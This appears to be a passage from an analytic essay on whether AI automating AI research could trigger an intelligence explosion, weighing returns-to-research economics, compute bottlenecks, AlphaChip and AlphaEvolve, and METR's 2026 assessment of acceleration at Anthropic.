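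Even a lasting speed-up would leave the main question open. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the Anthropic findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. More capable AI adds research labour, which has so far sped up progress without a shortage of computing for experiments, though that shortage could still appear. For doubling times to keep shrinking with a fixed supply of chips, each improvement has to add more research capacity than the next one uses up, and a graph of task lengths does not measure whether it does.

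## Whether automated research can outrun rising difficulty

Chipmakers kept the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years for decades, but doing so took more and more research. Skeptics often cite this as evidence that AI would also find each improvement harder than the last, and they are probably right. But growth can speed up even as research gets harder, as long as each improvement adds enough research capacity. In chips, the difficulty rose slowly compared with the gains.

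### How much research a doubling takes

The best-known figure is from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They were testing a common assumption in theories of economic growth, that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving by a constant percentage every year.

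Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing the total research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment around the world by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of such graduates the money could have hired, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year. They write about density but measure progress by the number of transistors on a processor, which they assumed grew at a steady 35% a year, the continuous rate at which a quantity doubles every two years. Since effort rose 18-fold and the growth rate stayed the same, each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much to that growth in 2014 as in 1971.

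The size of the increase depends on which spending counts. It is only 8-fold if each company's spending counts in proportion to the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. It is 352-fold for Intel and AMD alone, but this mostly reflects Intel's growth from a small company that accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling adds 30 million times as much density as the first did. It would be surprising if that took no more people than the first doubling. The objection is fair. Whether chip research got harder depends on whether one counts doublings or added transistors.

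### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad uses the 18-fold figure as part of a broader argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered.

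Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and the rest take longer and longer to catch. AI researchers would face the same rising difficulty as human ones, because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". Even a mild rise in difficulty would compound over the many rounds of improvement that an intelligence explosion requires.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instant and the rest stays as slow, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mining, factories and large amounts of energy, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Transistors also face physical limits, since the smallest are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

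His last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, exponentially more computing brings roughly linear gains in ratings, and the same pattern holds for Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modeling of oil reservoirs. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

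Thorstad uses the 18-fold figure against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a simple model of an intelligence explosion. In that model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of adding one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom supposed that a system doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he noted would roughly match Moore's law combined with better software. Each further unit of intelligence would then be easier to add. If the AI's own design effort also grew with its intelligence, growth would be hyperbolic. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was nowhere near constant. He is right, but how much this matters depends on how fast chips improved over the same period.

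### When growth speeds up

Economists use the same equation to argue for and against an explosion. Let A be the performance of a technology and L the research effort that goes into it. Then

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β),

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much more gets done when more researchers work at the same time. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly further improvement gets harder as the technology advances.

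For A to grow at a constant rate, L^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^(−β) falls. If A grows at the rate g_A and L at the rate g_L, this means λ × g_L = β × g_A, and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A / g_L.

The ratio r is the returns to research, or the number of times the technology doubles each time research effort doubles. Under steady growth, r is the same whether L is this year's effort or the total so far, because both take the same time to double.

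Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that a technology twice as good provides twice as much of it. Then L = cA, where c is a constant, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as the technology improves, so growth is hyperbolic. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. If r is below 1, each improvement adds less research capacity than the next one needs, and growth slows. Yudkowsky's "returns on cognitive reinvestment" is the same idea without the exponents.

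### What the test gives for chips

Over the 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, the transistor count doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled about four times. Dividing the transistor count's annual growth rate of 35% by research effort's 6.8% gives an r of about 5, far above 1. Their other measures of research spending also give an r above 1.

| Whose research spending counts | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
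|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 companies, weighted by their semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| A broader count of semiconductor research | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Difficulty rose more slowly in chips than in almost anything else Bloom and colleagues examined. They estimate a β of 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the US economy as a whole, and up to 7.2 for corn yields. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly, which they attribute to how fast companies expanded the research. For the US economy, r is only about 0.3.

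Suppose that r is 5, that λ is 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume, and that research effort starts to grow in proportion to the transistor count. Under the equation, the next three doublings then take about 18, 11 and 6 months, and the count becomes infinite after 3.6 years. Yudkowsky's equation for engineers who run on their own chips is the same calculation with a β of zero, and it reaches infinity after 2.9 years. On this model, all the rising difficulty behind the 18-fold figure would delay an explosion by about nine months.

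This undermines Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. Bostrom's model concerns the effort needed to add one more unit, which fell enormously for transistors, since 18 times the effort was adding about three million times as many a year. Bostrom assumed that the effort needed per added unit falls in proportion to 1/A. By the economists' figures, it fell in proportion to 1/A^0.8, which still produces hyperbolic growth if total effort grows in proportion to A. The correction is therefore right, but too small to stop the explosion.

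Thorstad's point about intelligence growing more slowly than computing power is harder to answer. If research ability grew only as the logarithm of computing power, the loop would die out. But twice as much computing power can also run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. The equation depends on the amount of research, so the additional researchers don't have to be more intelligent. They do have to find useful work to do at the same time, and how well they can do that depends on λ.

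The calculation has serious gaps, however. Most importantly, it assumes that research effort would grow with the transistor count. Transistors no longer reliably get cheaper, and if a chip with twice as many costs twice as much, a fixed budget pays for no additional AI researchers. With an r of 5, growth speeds up even if each doubling of the transistor count adds just 15% to research effort, but there is no feedback loop if it adds nothing.

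The value of r is probably also too high. Bloom and colleagues divided all research spending, including spending on computers, by wages, so a dollar of computing counts for no more in 2014 than in 1971. If a fifth of the spending had gone to computing that improved as fast as chips did, research effort would actually have grown by about 14% a year, and r would be about 2.5. Tyler said the curve already contains this help from computers.

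The returns may have fallen since 2014 as well. If the newest generation of chips is 15 to 23% denser than the last, and a generation takes two to three years, density is growing by 5 to 10% a year. With research effort still growing by about 7% a year, r would be roughly 0.7 to 1.5. The density figure comes from a weak source, but it shows that we can't assume r will stay at 5.

Finally, the equation leaves out the cost of factories and any delay in using improvements. The spending figures cover only research, while a new leading-edge plant costs billions more, and every improvement takes effect at once, as in Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations. So although the 18-fold figure is poor evidence that an explosion is impossible, an r of 5 doesn't show that chips could improve on anything like a 3.6-year schedule.

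### Returns to research on AI software

Better software gets more out of existing chips, so AI could improve software without waiting for a new factory. If A in the equation stands for the efficiency of AI software, doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. Whether automated research outruns rising difficulty then depends on whether r for software is above 1, and estimates fall on both sides of 1.

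Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* relies most on the open-source chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records. Each time its developers adopt an innovation, they estimate how much it raises the program's rating. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have raised the rating by the same amount, and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1.

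Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of problem-solving software. The median estimate was above 1 in all four cases, but none of the results is statistically significant. Each estimate compares a single average rate of improvement with the number of people publishing in the field. The argument also depends on how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run, whereas the computer vision data measure the computing power needed to train a program and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a program needs.

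Later papers provide less additional evidence than their number suggests. In a 2025 paper for the research organization Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI automates AI research. According to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a companion paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden, both papers draw heavily on Epoch AI's estimates, so neither independently confirms those estimates. Davidson and Houlden also assume that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reached its limits. That is 20 to 53 doublings, enough for a very large explosion.

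The highest recent estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found an r of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now within about 18 months of full automation.

Small differences in r matter a great deal. The table applies the simple equation to a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips, with λ set to 1. Efficiency initially triples every year, a common estimate of its current pace.

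| r | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient | Pace of progress by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 14 years | A quarter of the original |
| 1 | 6.3 years | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 3.7 years | 3 times the original |
| 1.9 | 1.8 years | 26 times the original |

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most complete attempt to apply the test to AI companies in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They estimate an r of about 1, because software efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and ask how much a higher score adds to research, rather than assuming that twice the efficiency brings twice the research.

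Doubling the efficiency of software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With an r of 1, those 4.5 points must double research productivity to keep the pace from slowing, so each point must raise it by about 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has been adding about 9%, and they see signs that this figure is rising. At 9%, 4.5 points raise research productivity by only about half, so the loop is not yet strong enough to speed up growth without more people or chips.

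That conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of r. In the cited studies, estimates of software efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the part of AI development and the model size studied. If research effort tripled each year, those figures imply an r of 0.4 to 2.1. At 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the current 9% would already exceed it. But research effort may be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI to write code internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

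The returns can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which training a model involves two kinds of computation and AI can improve only one of them. If the two cost the same at first, making one free only halves the total cost. This is Thorstad's bottleneck again, and it would produce a "growth spurt" that ends when AI can't reduce the cost any further. AI is likely to help most where results can be checked quickly, such as in making a program run faster, and least where checking requires a long experiment.

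Whether AI can get past such bottlenecks depends on what kind of progress it makes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If research requires every task to be completed, the pace of human work still limits progress when AI gains only in efficiency. The r in these estimates does not distinguish between the two kinds of gain.

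### Computing power for experiments

Even AI that could do every task would need computers to try out its ideas. Experiments already use most of the computing power that AI companies devote to research. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments in 2024 and the rest for final training runs. In an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, the number of chips would stay fixed, so millions of AI researchers might have to share the computers that a few thousand people use now.

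Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They treat research as a combination of computing power for experiments, E, and labor, L:

research effort = E^(2/3) × L^(1/3).

The exponents roughly match how companies divide their spending, since researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. In the data, E grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year, L at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. For labor alone, r is 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. Total research effort grew at 1.15 a year (2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85), which lowers r to about 0.96. AI would multiply the labor but not the chips. Doubling L raises research effort by only a third of a doubling, so the returns that matter for an explosion are about 0.3.

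That would rule out an explosion from software alone. But if more efficient software also means that experiments need less compute, E effectively doubles along with L, and the full 0.96 applies. That estimate is too close to 1 to determine from the data whether the true value is above or below 1.

The formula also assumes a particular degree of substitution between labor and computing power, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Ho and Whitfill's formula sets σ to 1. If σ is above 1, enough clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by choosing their experiments better. If it is below 1, they can't. With a σ of one half and equal weights, research effort is

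2 / (1/E + 1/L).

If E and L both start at 1, research effort is 1. Even with infinitely many researchers, it never rises above 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Labor and computing power are substitutes in the basic version of their model, but complements in a version that accounts for how large the leading AI models have become. If they are complements, a shortage of computing power would hold research back.

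They disagree because it is unclear how large an experiment must be to be useful. Suppose a company has ten times as much computing power as before, but the largest models now also need ten times as much to train. It can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but no more full-scale ones. If only full-scale experiments show what works, its computing power for research has not really grown.

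Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in vastly larger models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research might improve their methods. Epoch AI is cautious because software and hardware have historically improved at similarly rapid rates. The discovery of better algorithms may have depended on better hardware, in which case software progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

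Companies could settle much of this themselves. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper approach, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, computing power is not the constraint. Managers' guesses would be rough, but outsiders don't even know how companies divide their research budgets.

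### Fast loops and slow loops

AI could speed up its own development by improving software, chip designs, or the factories that make chips. These feedback loops differ in how long an improvement takes to produce additional research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay and the gain in research productivity from each improvement as basic properties of a loop.

| Loop | What has to happen before a gain speeds up research | Approximate delay | What holds it back |
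|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The company puts the new version to work, sometimes after training a new model | Almost none, or three months or more if it trains a new model | A fixed supply of chips |
| Chip design | Existing factories make the new chip, and data centers install it | Months to years | The current manufacturing process |
| Chip production | Engineers develop new processes and machines, and companies build and equip factories | Years | Construction, materials, energy and money |

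The software loop is by far the fastest because a company can give its AI researchers a better version almost immediately. But training a large model can take three months or longer. If every round required such a run and doubled the amount of research AI could do, ten doublings would take at least two and a half years. Chan and colleagues mention possible ways to avoid the wait, such as improving one model repeatedly after its main training or finding methods that need less training, but it is unclear how much these can help.

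With a delay of three years instead of three months, the same ten doublings would take 30 years. The longer delay matters more than the apparently high returns to chip research, because an r of 5 would strengthen the loop with every round but wouldn't shorten the rounds. Using AI for chip design avoids the wait for new factories but not the wait for the chips themselves, and the designs can only use transistors that the current process can make.

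The slow loops can still relieve the main shortage in the fast one, because more and better chips allow more experiments. AI companies can sell the services of a better model and spend the revenue on computing power, as they already do, so they don't have to design or make the chips themselves. Cunningham and colleagues show that feedback through software and feedback through spending add up, so together they could speed up growth even if each were too weak to do so alone. For example, two loops with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1, above the threshold of 1.

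Epoch AI likewise considers accelerating growth much easier to achieve from software and hardware together than from software alone. But growth that depends on both is limited by how quickly chips can be produced. If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, then no matter how fast the AI runs, AI research could speed up only about as fast as companies can build factories and data centers.

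## What AI's work on chips and on AI has shown so far

By late 2026, AI was designing parts of chips and writing most of the code at some AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes two views of such work. Some observers think that full automation of AI research is coming, while others see AI as another software tool like those engineers already use.

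A piece of evidence may show that engineers use AI as a tool, that AI does a whole piece of design work, or that a gain from AI has fed back into faster progress. The self-improvement claim depends on this feedback, which even a very useful tool may not produce.

### AlphaChip

In a 2021 paper in Nature, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described an AI system for floorplanning, the step in which engineers decide where to put a chip's large components, mostly blocks of memory. The system places these on a grid one at a time, and a conventional program then fits the small logic cells around them. Each finished layout gets a score based on how long and how crowded the wires are likely to be, and the system learns from these scores over many attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. Google also trained it on earlier chip blocks so that it could use what it had learned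 on new ones. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months.

Other researchers doubted that Google's method was better than older software. A group at the University of California, San Diego, which included the chip design specialist Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method as well as they could and published a comparison in 2023. Simulated annealing, which Intel had used for the 80386, and a commercial layout tool both often did better than Google's method. Kahng withdrew the commentary in which he had praised Google's paper in Nature. Google replied that the group had left out the training on earlier blocks and used far less computing power. Nature investigated and let the paper stand, with an addendum describing the method in more detail.

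Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Google keeps its chip designs secret. But Google still uses the system, which it named AlphaChip in 2024. By Google's own figures, AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in one generation of its AI chips, with wires 3.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts, and 25 blocks two generations later, with wires 6.2% shorter. So AI did a complete design task, whether or not older software could have done it as well. Google also trains its AI on these chips, so AI that improves the chips could in principle speed up its own improvement. But Google hasn't reported how much faster the shorter wires made the chips, or whether those chips led to a better AlphaChip any sooner.

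### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer code. Google's Gemini language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The method works only where an automatic test can measure success.

AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a chip circuit for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. Google's engineers checked the change and included it in a forthcoming AI chip. But the researchers acknowledged in their paper that the ordinary software for turning circuit descriptions into logic gates had independently found the same saving, so the chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve's small contribution.

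The change to Gemini's training came closer to technology improving itself. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made one important routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This took days instead of the months engineers would have needed. The two percentages imply that the routine took up only about 4 or 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that.

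AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the computing power that a dollar buys grows by 0.7% about every six days.

The faster routine is a case of feedback, since a model helped speed up the training of its successors. But the researchers called the gains "moderate" and wrote that improvements take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

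### Why one gain of 1% is not a loop

Suppose each generation of a model takes 100 days to train, and one generation finds a way to save 1% of that time. Every later generation then takes 99 days, so progress is about 1% faster from then on.

The saving could also speed up the search for further savings. If 1% more research yields 1% more savings, the original gain of 1% leads to another 0.01%, which leads to another 0.0001%. These add up to 1.0101%, so the feedback adds practically nothing. For the loop to keep going, each generation has to find a new saving of about the same size.

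| | Time for 10 generations | Time for 100 generations | Length of the 100th generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 1,000 days | 10,000 days | 100 days |
| A single saving of 1% | 991 days | 9,901 days | 99 days |
| A new saving of 1% in every generation | 956 days | 6,340 days | 37 days |

After ten generations, a sustained loop is only 35 days ahead of a single saving, so a weak loop would be hard to detect for years. AlphaEvolve's 1% gain could be part of a loop or a single saving, and only a series of such gains could show which.

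### Chip design after AlphaEvolve

In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's models had greatly reduced the area of some components in the chip it was developing with Broadcom, even though engineers had already optimized those components by hand. He added that the engineers would have thought of the same improvements themselves. The models saved them time, because the improvements were often already on their list but perhaps a month away.

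In March 2026, the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agent had designed a complete processor in 12 hours, from a 219-word description to a finished layout, without human help. The processor is simple, and Verkor compared it to a low-end Intel laptop chip of 2011. The agent designed it for a simulated manufacturing process that universities use for research, so no factory could make it as it stands.

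Mirhoseini and Goldie have since founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to build AI that designs the chips it runs on. Investors valued it at about $4 billion in January 2026. The valuation reflects their hopes and isn't evidence of whether chips are improving faster.

Progress in chips has not accelerated since AI began to contribute, as neither density nor computing power per dollar is doubling faster than before. TSMC's newest generation seems to have increased density by less than usual, and computing power per dollar is doubling about every 21 months, close to the old pace. AI may have kept progress from slowing further, as earlier design tools did.

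### How much of AI research AI does

Companies most often report the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. In May 2026, according to Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted, compared with a few percent before February 2025. Its code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Engineers still direct and review the work, so these figures mostly show AI being used as a tool.

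Anthropic also gives every new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. The task is a complete piece of engineering, but it has a fixed goal and an automatic score. The starting code also leaves room for a 52-fold improvement, which Anthropic's real training code presumably does not.

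In a more open-ended research project from April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The worst expected result was the weak model's own performance, and the best was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between these two results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and decided how to score it. This is the clearest case of AI doing a whole piece of research, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, so it isn't evidence that AI's research is feeding back into better AI.

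Anthropic also tested whether AI can judge what to do next. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time when the suggestion came from the best model of November 2025, and 64% when it came from Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly, the improvement in five months is more informative than the 64% itself, which doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

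### Faster workers and faster research

A controlled trial should be able to measure any time AI saves researchers. IBM's Japanese-language article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes the best-known trial, which METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

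The programmers mostly used AI models from early 2025, which are now far out of date. METR began a second trial later that year, and programmers from the first one took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. Many participants were also unwilling to submit tasks they might have to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helps most. Such comparisons get harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

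Benchmarks are easier to run than trials, but they can make AI look more useful than it is. METR (2025) had an AI agent try some of the tasks from the first trial and found that its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. The time allowed can also change whether AI or humans score higher. In RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks that METR published in 2024, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic reports that they now pass nearly all of CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers. Fifteen months earlier, they succeeded about 20% of the time.

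People at AI companies report much larger gains than the trials have measured. In March 2026, 130 research staff at Anthropic gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an average of about 12 times for users of the company's best internal model in October, twice the figure of a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regards the October answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them in informal polls with little effort, and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

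Some of the gap comes from what people count. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable their work had become, as well as how much faster. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display that would have taken a long time by hand. The time saved looks large, but without AI the researcher might never have built the display.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the productivity gain from the amount of code written. If Anthropic's code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, standard economic models imply that an eightfold increase in code means each researcher gets more than twice as much done. Others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about quality and concision, since a program that does the same job in twice as many lines would count as twice the output.

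### Whether the trend has bent

If AI is speeding up AI research, AI capabilities should improve faster. On a graph of capability over time, a single breakthrough would produce a jump, after which progress would continue at the old rate. A lasting speed-up would make the line steeper, and recursive self-improvement would make it keep getting steeper.

Anthropic tracks its models' capabilities with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Before Mythos Preview, the scores of its best models rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which is about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, scored close to the old trend. At that stage, the data fit a one-time jump about as well as a faster rate of progress.

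A new training method can also speed up progress, as reinforcement learning may have done for task lengths. Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress since 2023 has been faster than a single straight-line trend would imply. The best fit was one line for ordinary language models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. AI was still contributing little to research when this speedup began.

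Combining companies' revenues can also make growth appear to accelerate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the revenue growth of leading AI companies as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total grew faster, even if neither company's growth rate rose.

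The best evidence of feedback is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which METR staff worked on for 11 weeks using internal data and about 15 interviews. They found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Much of the difference from earlier readings came from unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models' scores alone could still be read as a single jump at Mythos, but the internal models' scores continue along a steeper line.

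METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

The size of the change is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialized for benchmarks than its competitors' models. Infobae adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase, and that the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check.

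Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them.

Anthropic had been more cautious in its own reports. In August 2026, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the company had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety rules attach consequences to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have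 crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public report understated the acceleration.

So a change of slope has probably occurred at one company, on well-specified tasks, and AI has probably caused most of it. One year of data can't show whether the line is still getting steeper. If the pace doubled once and then held, Anthropic's models should gain about two more years' worth of progress at the old pace by October 2027. If it doubles again, they should gain closer to four. The trend in task length can't serve as a second check, because the best models can now handle tasks of lengths that METR can't measure reliably.

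### How people read the evidence in late 2026

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger boost to researchers, because progress comes from both more computing power and better software. If each used to contribute half and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

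If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, effective labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up in software, so speeding up software progress two to three times takes about four to nine times as much labor. Maintaining that pace takes even more as the easier discoveries run out, and Cotra estimates an increase of about ten times.

Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on weighting labor and experiments equally. Ho and Whitfill give labor a weight of one third, which would require a boost equal to the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times. The upper end is well above the 12-fold gain, so AI may also be helping the staff get more out of each experiment.

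METR's finding surprised some people who follow the field closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

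According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano expected in 2018 that some years of visible acceleration would serve as a warning, but he now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies do not slow down.

Many people who use AI at work see nothing like this. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses this complaint from a reader who uses AI every day. Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. But AI could speed up AI research before it transforms most other jobs, because researchers can divide much of their work into experiments with measurable results.

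On November 27, 2026, Patel hosted a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, though Erdil said 10 to 20% in the debate. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, whereas Erdil's median date was 2040. Both considered even the lower probability high enough to require serious planning.

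They disagreed mainly about whether software alone can drive an explosion. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that a software-only loop would continue through many orders of magnitude. METR's finding shows that AI can add to progress when the supply of chips is growing too. It doesn't show that software alone is enough, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing while its progress sped up. Showing that would require a company's progress to keep accelerating after its computing power stopped growing.
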